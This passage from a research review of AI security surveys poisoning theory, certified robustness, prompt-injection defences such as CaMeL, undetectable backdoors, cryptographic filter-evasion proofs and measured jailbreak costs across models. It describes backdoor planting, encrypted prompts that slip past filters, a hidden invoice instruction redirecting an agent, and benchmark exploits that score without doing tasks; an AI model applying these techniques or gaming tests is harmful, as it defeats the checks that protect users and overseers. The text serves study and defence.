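where α is the strength in training and A, B and C depend on the data and the poisoned share. If A = 1, B = 4 and C = 1, the weight is 0.20 at α = 1, peaks at 0.25 when α = 2 and falls to 0.12 at α = 8. A very strong trigger makes the poisoned examples so easy to classify that the model needs only a small weight to get them right. That small weight then barely responds to the weaker trigger the attacker can use later.

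Flynn and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in ResNet-18 on two classes of CIFAR-10, with 5% of the data poisoned. Accuracy on clean images rose as the trigger got stronger. Seddik and Seddik found no such peak because their attacker uses the same trigger strength during and after training.

This theory allows for a limited amount of data, but it still represents the poison as a share of that data. When the share is small, A and C are both roughly proportional to it. A share 20 times smaller therefore moves the peak to a trigger about 4.5 times stronger and makes the peak about 4.5 times lower. Even an attacker who chooses the best trigger strength does worse as the share falls, so this theory doesn't explain a constant number of poisoned examples either.

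Flynn and colleagues also proved that the most damaging trigger points in the direction in which the clean data varies least. Seddik and Seddik's formula gives the same result, although their text describes the opposite. This result for linear models may not carry over to an agent that has been through several stages of training. Hu and colleagues' string of rare characters did much worse as a trigger than their file paths, although the result might suggest it would work best because clean text almost never contains it.

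### General damage

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much poisoning harms a model's ordinary performance. They pretrained language models on data with different poisoned shares ε and found that perplexity on clean text rose roughly in proportion to ε^a. The exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time.

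A smooth theory would normally give an exponent of exactly 2. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, whose best value is 0 for clean data and 1 for poisoned data, and the loss is half the squared distance from the best value. Training then minimises

(1 − ε)θ²/2 + ε(θ − 1)²/2,

which is lowest at θ = ε. The loss on clean data rises from 0 to ε²/2, so ten times as much poison does 100 times as much damage. Halder and colleagues proved that the damage is generally quadratic whenever the loss is smooth and the clean model sits at a proper minimum. The poison shifts the parameters in proportion to ε, and near a minimum the loss grows with the square of the shift.

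To get a fractional exponent, they add two ingredients. The data is heavy-tailed, which means that rare, extreme examples carry much of the information, and the training method limits the influence of any one example to a level τ. A low limit throws away clean information and causes an error proportional to τ^(−β). A high limit lets the poison cause an error proportional to ετ^γ. The two errors balance when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/(β+γ)), and squaring the error gives damage proportional to

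ε^(2β/(β+γ)).

With β = 3 and γ = 1, the exponent is 1.5, so ten times as much poison does about 32 times as much damage.

The exponent also depends on how much clean data there is for each parameter. In one version of the model, the exponent is 1 when clean data is plentiful and 0.5 when it is limited, so removing 99% of the poison would cut the damage 100-fold in the first case but only 10-fold in the second. When data is limited, a single poisoned example can dominate the estimate of a parameter, whereas plentiful clean data dilutes that example's effect.

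Halder and colleagues suggest that training time acts as the limit in language models, because a short run never fully learns the directions in which the loss changes slowly. They found signs of the necessary heavy tail in a model with 168 million parameters, but they call the link to language models a hypothesis. The theory allows exponents from 0 to 2, depending on the model and the stage of training, so a fractional exponent only weakly supports it. Predicting a model's exponent before anyone has trained it would be a better test.

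A drop in general performance is also an unreliable sign of a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on standard tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

### Which images are hard to poison

Some attackers want a model to mislabel one particular image, without using a trigger. They make tiny changes to a small share of the training images and leave the labels alone. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, tried to predict which images are hardest to attack this way. In 900 attacks on pictures of planes, with 1% of the training data poisoned, the average success rate was 79%, but results varied widely. While 59% of the attacks worked every time, 17% worked less than 40% of the time.

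Their prediction needs only models trained on clean data. They trained 100 of them, checked each image after each of 40 rounds of training, and scored it by how often the models labelled it correctly. An image with a high score should be harder to poison. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 plane images with the highest scores, compared with 94% on the 50 with the lowest.

The prediction is much weaker away from these extremes. Among 200 randomly chosen planes, the correlation between the score and the success of the same attack was only −0.14, though it was −0.51 for another attack. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, one test showed the reverse of the predicted pattern, with attacks succeeding on 66% of attempts against the highest-scoring images and 25% against the lowest. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of training images per class.

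The score also predicts an attack's success better when the attacker poisons less of the data. For pictures of dogs, poisoning 1% of the data gave success rates of 96% for high-scoring images and 99% for low-scoring ones. At 0.1%, the rates were 26% and 66%.

Xu and colleagues also estimated the minimum share of poison needed to give an image a particular wrong label. Their estimates correctly ranked the easiest and hardest wrong labels for 8 of the 10 classes in CIFAR-10. For planes and their hardest wrong label, the average estimated minimum was 0.24% of the training set, or about 120 images. The real attack used about 500 poisoned images and still failed 43% of the time.

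## Guarantees and proofs of impossibility

The forecasts for jailbreaks and data poisoning are based on attacks that people have already tried, so a new attack can prove the forecasts wrong. A proof can also cover untried attacks, if someone can state exactly what the attacker may do and what counts as failure. Researchers have proved such guarantees for a few problems in machine learning. For some others, they have proved that certain kinds of defence can't always work.

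### Drowning out small changes

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's answer. Randomised smoothing is the leading method for large image classifiers. The defender makes thousands of copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. The noise is much larger than the attacker's change, so the change has little effect on the vote.

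Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change the vote can withstand. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the classifier gives the winning answer for a share p of the noisy copies, where p is more than half. The winner then stays the same for every altered image within an l2 distance of

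R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, because 90% of a bell curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.5, the radius R is 0.64, and it rises to 1.16 if p rises to 0.99. A distance of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel by the full range of 255, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would be worst for the defender. The attacker's change shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by some distance d. The shift does the most damage if the classifier's boundary is flat and at right angles to it, and the winning share then falls to

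Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

In the example with p = 0.9, a shift of 0.3 lowers the share from 90% to about 75%, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to half. Every other classifier with the same p keeps at least as large a share under the same shift. The proof does not depend on how the classifier works, so it applies to networks of any size and to any attack within the radius.

The defender has to estimate p from a sample. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same answer, the defender can conclude only that p is at least 99.93%, which limits R to about 3.2σ. Ten times as many copies would raise that limit only to 3.8σ.

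This sampling takes a lot of computation. *RRISE* (2026) puts the computation for certifying 50,000 ImageNet photographs, with up to 100,000 copies of each, at over 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two minutes per photograph. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* that one later method needed 52 minutes for a single image. Their own method cuts the computation by a factor of 85 on average compared with methods of that type.

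Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model labels correctly with a certificate of at least the given radius. The table shows how it has improved on ImageNet, with accuracy on unaltered images in brackets.

| | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 12% (44%) |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% (79%) | 64% (79%) | 29% (68%) |

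Much of the gain came from removing the noise before classifying. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) put an existing image-cleaning model in front of an ordinary classifier and certified 71% at radius 0.5. The later figure of 74% may not be a real improvement, because Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 images, which leaves a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

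These radii are also small. A typical ImageNet input has 150,528 colour values, and an attacker who changes each of them by 4/255, the limit on the robustness leaderboard, moves the image an l2 distance of about 6. A certificate of radius 0.5 covers changing every value by only a third of one brightness step. The leaderboard's 62% accuracy against known attacks therefore can't be compared directly with the certified 74%, which is guaranteed against all attacks but only for much smaller changes.

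Some certificates need no sampling. If a network's output can change by at most K per unit of change in its input, and its score is s above the decision boundary, no change smaller than s/K can alter the answer. Designers have to build the whole network so that K stays small, which has hurt accuracy. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026, *LipNeXt*) trained a network of this kind with two billion parameters and certified 22.4% of ImageNet at radius 1.0, up from 14.2% for an earlier design. The new network's accuracy on unaltered images was only 41%.

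### Why text has no radius

Smoothing can be used with data other than images and noise other than Gaussian. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) sets out a general form in which the defender chooses a kind of noise and a measure of distance. For example, a defender could smooth text by replacing words at random, and certify that changing any three words of a prompt would not change whether a chatbot refuses.

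That guarantee would be of little use against jailbreaks. An attacker can type anything, so they aren't limited to three changes from some original prompt and can ask for the same forbidden thing in different words. The number of words changed is also a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. "Do not send the money" and "Do send the money" differ by one word, but an agent should respond to them differently.

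### A definition that works

Differential privacy limits the effect of changing one record, roughly as smoothing limits the effect of small changes to pixels. Cohen and colleagues note that the first smoothing guarantee for ImageNet used inequalities from differential privacy.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined differential privacy in 2006. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and let M be a randomised computation, such as training a model. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

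P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S).

An old survey trick meets this definition. A researcher asks students whether they have ever cheated in an exam, and each student secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, the student answers truthfully. If it lands tails, the student flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has cheated says "yes" 75% of the time, and someone who hasn't says it 25% of the time. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. The researcher can still estimate how many students cheated, because the randomness from the coins averages out.

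Suppose a teacher thinks there is a 1% chance that a particular student cheated. If the student answers "yes", the teacher should raise that estimate only to 2.9%. This holds however much computing power the teacher has and whatever the teacher does with the answer later. Like semantic security, the definition covers every attacker, but it doesn't need a hardness assumption.

The guarantee weakens with repetition because the values of ε add up. If a student answers the question ten times with new coin flips, the ratio can reach 3^10, or 59,049. The same arithmetic applies to groups of records, so an attacker who plants k poisoned documents can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^(kε). With ε = 1 and the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used, that limit is about 10^108, which is too large to rule anything out.

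Nobody has an equivalent of differential privacy for jailbreaks. The description of the NeurIPS workshop *Foundations of Language Model Security* acknowledges that the field lacks a comparable shared definition. One reason is that differential privacy never requires anyone to judge an output. It only compares what happens with and without one record. A similar definition for chatbots might compare a model with a version that never learned anything dangerous, and require their answers to be nearly indistinguishable. But someone would have to decide which knowledge to remove, which is difficult because much of the chemistry behind a poison is also in textbooks.

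### Keeping instructions and data apart

Prompt injection is easier to define because the failure can be an action the user never asked for. Designers can therefore try to guarantee that hidden instructions won't cause such actions, even if they fool the model.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, is the best-known design of this kind. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its parts. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan. A quarantined model reads untrusted material but can't use tools. Ordinary program code carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before every action.

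Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the plumber's latest invoice. The privileged model writes a short program that finds the invoice, uses the quarantined model to extract the amount and pays it into the plumber's saved account. If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger, the instruction may mislead the quarantined model, but that model cannot send email, and the program has no step that forwards the inbox. The invoice could still give a false amount. Because the program records that the amount came from an email, a policy could require the user to approve it.

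The guarantee is that untrusted text can't add actions to the plan or send data where the policy forbids. It holds whatever the text contains, so defenders don't have to predict the next attack. But like a reference monitor, it protects only as well as its list of permissions. It also doesn't stop an attacker from corrupting an answer that the agent only shows to the user, such as a summary of a web page.

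On AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under prompt injection, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that it completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That loss is modest, but its size depends on the tasks. A user who says "do whatever this email asks" wants untrusted text to choose the actions, which the design prevents. The NeurIPS workshop description treats it as an open question whether any secure system must give up some usefulness.

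The code around the models can also weaken the guarantee. CaMeL's plans run in a Python-like language, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that this makes it hard to prove where information can flow. For example, an error can change which step runs next, so untrusted data that causes an error may influence the program in a way the policy doesn't track. The paper suggests a stricter language that builds permissions into its types, so a tool could check a plan before it runs.

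### Why prompt injection is not SQL injection

CaMeL puts the boundary between instructions and data outside the model. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers shouldn't expect such a boundary inside the model. David C wrote the article because many security professionals assumed that prompt injection and SQL injection were alike.

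Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database treats commands and values differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can mark some of the text as data, or train the model to give that text less weight, but David C describes these methods as adding a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't make one. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix.

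David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable". The article recommends using ordinary code to limit what the system can do, and cites CaMeL as an early example. It also repeats a rule from an online discussion, that a model reading text from someone should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an agent that reads email from strangers could do only what a stranger may do. The article suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

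This is an argument about how current models work, and David C doesn't present it as a proof. It fits the evidence that some injection has succeeded against every tested model. It is also consistent with the large differences between models, since a model with no firm boundary can still be very hard to confuse.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Some limits do have proofs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits in it.

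Their simplest method uses a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message but that anyone can check. The company adds a check to the model that treats part of each application as a message and a few other digits, such as the last digits of the requested amount, as its signature. The model approves the loan if the signature is valid and otherwise behaves normally. Anyone who found an application that the altered model treats differently from the original would have forged a signature. So if forgery is infeasible, the bank cannot feasibly find the backdoor by testing the model on applications.

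An engineer who inspected the model's parameters might still notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore built another backdoor that stays hidden even from someone who has all the parameters and the training data. It works for a simple network whose first layer consists of random numbers. The company draws these numbers from a distribution that looks like ordinary random noise but contains a secret pattern, and adding that pattern to any input reverses the network's decision. Distinguishing these numbers from ordinary noise would require solving a lattice problem of the kind used in some encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

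Goldwasser and colleagues call this a proof of concept. Developers of modern networks go on to train the first layer, and the proof doesn't show that the hidden pattern would survive that training. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can learn the secret by subtracting one from the other. The signature backdoor doesn't have that weakness, and it can survive further training.

These results mean that no efficient test can always tell a robust classifier from one in which every input has an adversarial example. They don't contradict randomised smoothing, which works with any classifier because it uses voting to build a new one and certifies that instead. The new classifier is robust within the certified radius even if the original has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a form of smoothing as a remedy, but it fails if the company knows how much noise the bank will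 add and designs a backdoor that needs a larger change.

### Prompts that a filter cannot read in time

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result about filters that inspect prompts before a language model sees them. Its main theorem assumes that the filter has much less computation than the model, which is usually true because a filter as large as the model would be expensive. It also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to make but take others a fixed amount of work to solve.

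The standard puzzle is to start with a number, square it many times and keep only the remainder after dividing by n. For example, if n = 77, starting with 2 and squaring ten times gives the remainder of 2^1,024. Someone who doesn't know the factors of 77 has to do all ten squarings. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can use a theorem of Euler's to replace the exponent 1,024 with its remainder after division by 60, which is 4, so the answer is 2^4 = 16. With a huge n and billions of squarings, this shortcut saves an enormous amount of work, and nobody knows how to speed up the repeated squaring by using more computers.

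The attacker encrypts a harmful request so that reading it requires solving such a puzzle. The result looks like a string of random digits. The attacker then has a language model write an innocent-looking prompt, using these digits wherever the model would normally choose a word at random. A target model with the decoding method can recover the digits from the words, solve the puzzle and obey the request. A filter without time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

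The theorem shows that such a target model exists, not that any company has built one. An ordinary chatbot doesn't search its users' word choices for puzzles. Ball and colleagues concede that their model is contrived, but reply that weaknesses that seemed contrived have led to real attacks before. In 2016, for example, a thief stole over $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum through a flaw that had once seemed purely theoretical. The theorem matters most for a model whose developer nobody trusts, because the developer could build in the decoding. Ball and colleagues also prove a version in which the model and the attacker share a secret key. In that version, even a filter with more computing power than the model fails.

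They also prove that filtering a model's answers can be infeasible. The proof relies on an invented measure of harm, which counts an answer as harmful if it contains a hidden puzzle with a harmful solution. The proof doesn't apply where harm is easy to check, as when a program searches each answer for a known secret.

### No complete rulebook

Other proofs use the limits of logic and computation instead of cryptography. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers an AI that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides whether to run them. A program must never do one forbidden thing, such as opening a safe.

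Consider a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The program is safe only if no such number exists, which is Goldbach's conjecture and remains unproven. More generally, a program could run any other program and open the safe if that program ever stops. A gatekeeper that approved every safe program and no unsafe ones could therefore recognise every program that runs forever, and Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no procedure can do this. Watching a program will eventually reveal any violation, but no finite amount of watching can prove that one will never occur.

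The proof assumes that programs may run without limit. With a time limit, the gatekeeper can always decide, but for some programs it needs nearly all of that time. Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty comes from programs designed to cause it, not from typical ones. A gatekeeper can avoid the problem by approving only programs it can prove safe, as Rust's compiler does for memory errors, but it will then reject some harmless ones.

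The best-known result of this kind comes from Apostol Vassilev, the lead author of NIST's taxonomy. In June 2026, NIST announced that he had proved that "no finite set of guardrails" is universally robust against adversarial prompts. The proof appeared in a journal that May, and an earlier version, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), gives the details.

Vassilev assumes that prompts can be of any length, that a policy blocks infinitely many of them, and that a checker accepts a statement only if it comes with a valid proof. He considers the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so the statement is true for all but finitely many of the blocked prompts. If the checker could confirm it for one of them, a short program could search through all prompts and proofs until it found a confirmed case,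 and output that prompt. The program's length would be the number of bits needed to write n, plus a fixed amount. For n = 1,000,000, writing n takes 20 bits. With a large enough n, the program would be far shorter than n bits, yet it would output a prompt proven to require a program longer than n bits, which is a contradiction. The checker therefore can't confirm any of these true statements.

This is a version of a theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, and the reasoning is sound up to this point. Vassilev then concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, which doesn't follow. The unprovable statement is about how briefly a program can describe a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful. A filter can block a prompt without determining the length of its shortest description. In the proof, x is one of the prompts the policy already blocks.

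A filter that blocks everything is a simple counterexample. It is useless, but no prompt gets past it, so any correct theorem would have to require the filter to let acceptable prompts through. Vassilev's conclusion may well be true of every useful chatbot, but the long record of broken defences supports it better than this proof does.

### What a bypass costs

Even a correct proof that a bypass exists would not show how much computation it takes to find one. Every cipher with a finite key has a bypass, because an attacker can guess the key. Trying every 128-bit AES key at a trillion keys a second would take about 10^19 years, so knowing that the right key exists does not help an attacker.

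The cryptographic results are more informative about the amount of work involved. Goldwasser and colleagues show that finding their backdoor by testing takes as much work as forging a signature, while using it takes almost none for someone with the key. Ball and colleagues give similar limits for their filter. But these results apply to a model that someone has deliberately built to deceive, so a bank can't use them to estimate how much work an outsider would need to hijack an agent that its developer trained in good faith.

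Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating frequently and planning for quick recovery, to make a new exploit cost more than attackers can spend. This advice doesn't depend on his theorem. If the theorem were right, it would apply equally to Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon, although Kurakin and colleagues found Argon much harder to hijack.

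## What shared definitions, measurements and institutions are needed

A company that wants to make attacks too expensive, as Vassilev recommends, first has to know what they cost now. Few testers measure this, and those who do use different units. Researchers and government agencies have proposed shared definitions, measurements and records so that people can compare results across laboratories and years. The US government funded a similar effort in computer security during the 2010s, with mixed results.

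### An earlier science of security

JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, published *Science of Cyber-Security* for the Department of Defense in 2010. The group found no laws of nature in the subject, because people design both the systems and the attacks. It recommended a common language and university research centres, and suggested learning from fields such as cryptography, game theory and epidemiology.

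The National Security Agency soon began funding such centres, first at Carnegie Mellon, North Carolina State and the University of Illinois. The centres worked on five "hard problems", including how to measure security and how to determine a system's security from that of its parts. The programme also started an annual conference and a prize for the best scientific paper.

The first prize went to Joseph Bonneau for a study of almost 70 million Yahoo users' passwords. People had usually described password strength with a single number, but Bonneau asked how many guesses an attacker would need. A typical password is no harder to guess than a random three-digit number if the attacker gets only a few guesses at each account, and about as hard as a random six-digit number if the attacker can keep guessing.

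This was an advance, but it measures only one narrow quantity. Herley and van Oorschot reviewed security research in 2017 and found that it still often fell short of basic scientific standards. The programme produced papers, a research community and some good measurements, but no general theory that an engineer could use to predict how secure a new system will be.

### Agreeing on what counts as a failure

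The 2026 NeurIPS workshop on language model security covers three questions. The first is how to formalise security and what theory can contribute. The second is whether researchers can design tests that others can repeat and that developers can't easily game. The third is whether making a system secure must make it less useful, and where people have proved that security is possible or impossible. According to the workshop description, engineers who secure a system by design still have to start again for each use.

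Vague definitions already cause practical problems. Willison (2026) noted in June 2026 that Anthropic still claimed nobody had found a "universal jailbreak" against its Claude Mythos model. By then, a jailbreak had prompted a response from the US government, and Anthropic classified it as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Without an agreed distinction between universal and narrow jailbreaks, outsiders can't check Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal one.

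Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) draw such a line in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They test models for the research organisation FAR.AI on five kinds of dangerous request, and call a jailbreak universal if it works on more than 75% of requests of at least one kind. The threshold is arbitrary, since a jailbreak that works on 76% of requests about explosives counts as universal and one that works on 74% of requests of each kind doesn't. But anyone can apply it and get the same answer.

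Testers also need to know what a model is supposed to do. A report from the hacker conference DEF CON, quoted in Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'*, says that documentation of models' intended behaviour is too fragmented for public red teaming, in which outsiders attack a system to find its flaws. In April, Fortune (2026) described overlapping frameworks and little agreement on where to start.

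Rando and colleagues prefer to begin with small, exactly defined problems. Machine unlearning, which means removing something from a trained model, began with such a problem. The goal was to remove one training record and end up with a model indistinguishable from one that had never seen it, and researchers found exact solutions. They now try to remove whole subjects, such as dangerous knowledge about biological weapons, while keeping the rest of biology, but nobody can say exactly what success would mean.

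*Claudini* (2026) provides some evidence that solving a toy problem can help with the real one, at least for attackers. AI agents developed search methods for making a model output ten randomly chosen tokens, a task with no practical use but an exact score. The best of these methods then succeeded in every prompt injection test against a different model, which its developers had trained to resist such attacks. The best existing automated method, after careful tuning, succeeded 82% of the time.

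Researchers also have to leave a small problem unchanged for years to measure progress with it, as they did with the standard test of image robustness.

### What an attack costs

Cryptographers and security engineers have long used the term "work factor" for the effort an attacker needs. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to jailbreaks by counting arithmetic operations. A language model with N parameters needs about 2N operations for each token it processes, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 trillion to write a 250-token answer. Ehghaghi and colleagues add up the operations for every step of an attack, including those of any second model that helps write the prompts. They then find how much computation the attack needs, on average, to succeed on half of the harmful requests.

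The table gives this figure, in trillions of operations, for the open model Tulu 3 at four stages of its training. The attacker had up to ten steps per request.

| Stage of training | Gradient search | Rewriting by a second model | Ready-made templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction training | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| After training on example answers | not reached | not reached | 52.4 |
| After training on preferences | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
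| After reinforcement learning | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |

The model was hardest to attack after the second stage, and later training made it easier. The third row also shows why computation matters when comparing attacks. Within ten steps, rewriting succeeded on 75% of requests and templates on 67%, but templates reached the halfway mark with about half the computation, so an attacker with limited computation would choose them.

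Counting operations can overstate the security of a large model, because the model takes more computation to run. Under gradient search, the number of operations needed for an attack rose 20-fold between a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so much of the increase probably comes from running it. The success rate within ten steps also fell from 99% to 73%, so the larger model was somewhat harder to break.

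*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a simpler measure that combines whether an attack succeeds and how many steps it takes into one score. A jailbreak gets full credit if it works at the first step, less if it works later, and none if it fails. A single score is convenient for ranking models, but a low one could mean that attacks rarely work or that they work slowly, and a defender would respond differently to each.

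A buyer would probably find a price in dollars most useful. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random combinations of 67 known jailbreak techniques on each of four leading models. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and estimate that finding one costs about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. About one in 16 random combinations therefore worked on Grok and one in 56 on Gemini, at roughly $4 to $5 per try.

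Timm and colleagues found no working combinations for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. After 1,000 failures, the true share of working combinations could still be as high as about 0.3%. They therefore give only a minimum cost for these two models, and estimate that costs across all four models vary more than a hundredfold.

The price also depends on who is searching. When experts chose the combinations, 385 of 500 (77%) were universal for Grok and 231 of 500 (46%) for Gemini. An expert would need only one or two tries on Grok, though the expert's time also costs money. Random search did predict where experts would do best, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between the two sets of success rates across ten pairs of model and subject. This is encouraging for cheap testing, but it covers only the two weaker models.

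All these figures are upper limits on the resources an attacker needs. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, and those attacks can be much stronger. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted estimates of an attacker's work for a similar reason. Estimates of the work needed for factoring became reliable only after mathematicians had studied the same few methods for decades.

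### How much each layer adds

Developers who stack several safeguards need to know how much harder each one makes an attack. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss only 1% if they fail independently, but still 10% if they miss the same attacks.

*Gandalf the Red* (2025) studied this with a public game in which players try to trick a language model into revealing a password. Only 14.5% of the attacks were blocked by every defence, which suggests that the defences caught different attacks and that combining them helps. Some players still beat the combined defences.

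*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tests whether pairs of safeguards fail on the same requests more often than chance would explain. Some requests are easier than others, so even unrelated safeguards will often fail on the same ones. To account for this, the researchers ran one attack twice against a model with no safeguards. The correlation between the two runs was 0.62, and none of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a measurably higher correlation. The safeguards did not fail independently, but the experiment was too imprecise to show whether similar safeguards share weaknesses.

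In the same study, a filter reduced one attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, but a different attack got past it 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. Because a filter's effectiveness depends on the attack, a developer can't measure each filter once and multiply the results to estimate how well several filters work together.

### Results that other people can repeat

Rando and colleagues complain that companies change their models without saying so, which can make experiments impossible to repeat. Fixed public models would solve this, and many researchers already use models whose parameters anyone can download. The main objection is that a downloaded model lacks the filters around a commercial product, and those filters can greatly change the results.

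A lasting record would also have to preserve the whole working system, because keeping the model is not enough if the software around it stops working. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) looked for runnable defences against adversarial examples. They started from over 600,000 papers and narrowed them to 211 that had public code and differed enough from one another. After a few hours' work on each, they could reproduce only 46. Some of the code needed outdated libraries, and some came without instructions for training the model.

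Public challenges are another way to make results comparable. The competition that chose AES worked partly because every team attacked the same fixed designs. The nearest equivalents for language models are large contests. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) lists one from 2025 that collected 1.8 million attacks on 22 models in 44 realistic scenarios. But companies often replace their models within months, whereas AES has stayed the same since 2001. FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard as new models appear, so a model's position will depend partly on which version of the test was used.

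The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) makes the strongest criticism of such tests. It argues that publishing a benchmark often contaminates it, because developers can then train on the questions. It also cites UC Berkeley research in which a program could exploit eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents to get nearly perfect scores without completing a single task. Organisers can reduce contamination by keeping part of the test secret and replacing that part regularly, but then outsiders can't check it.

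### Forecasts written down in advance

A researcher who already knows the results can easily find a formula that fits them. Registering a forecast before the test prevents this. The forecast would have to name the model, the safeguards, the attacker, the budget and the scoring method, which are roughly the details a claim needs to be predictive.

One common scoring rule is the Brier score, (p − r)², where p is the forecast probability and r is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that an attack will succeed in 5 to 10% of attempts. The forecast scores 0.04 if the success rate falls in that range and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time, so a theory has to average less than that to be useful. It should also beat the simple forecast that the next model will do as well as the last one.

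Registered forecasts are still rare in this field. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* registered its study of text classifiers in advance, but most of the forecasting papers on jailbreaks tested their formulas on their own data. A better-known successful forecast was about ability rather than security. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that in early 2025 a team of AI security researchers predicted that the best score on a programming benchmark would rise from about 60% to 87% in a year, which was close to the actual result.

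Security is harder to forecast because the attacker changes too. Forecasters could register one forecast for a fixed attacker and another for next year's attackers, and score them separately.

### A record of attacks and failures

There is no record of attacks on AI systems comparable to the one EPSS uses to forecast which software vulnerabilities attackers will exploit. At a NIST (2026) event on AI incidents in May, James Perry of the security company CrowdStrike presented a draft framework for investigating attacks on AI systems. According to Perry's abstract, the evidence often disappears quickly, and many systems never log it.

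It is also unclear what an entry in such a record should contain. An ordinary vulnerability is a mistake in a particular version of a program, and engineers can usually confirm a fix. A jailbreak may work 5% of the time, on some subjects, until the developer changes a filter. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) points out that automated attack programs typically save what worked without recording the conditions that made it work, so developers can respond only with general screening. A record useful for forecasting would need those conditions and the failed attempts, because nobody can calculate a success rate from successes alone.

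Companies have reasons to keep such records private, since logs may contain customers' data and a public entry may help other attackers. Software companies have dealt with the second problem for decades, usually by delaying publication until they have a fix. This approach works less well for prompt injection, which may never have a complete fix.

### When AI agents write the attacks

Designing an adaptive attack takes an expert's time, and *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether AI agents can do this work. An agent receives a defence's paper and code, and has to write a program that produces images the defended model misclassifies. The benchmark includes 51 versions of defences from real research and 24 simplified ones from a training course.

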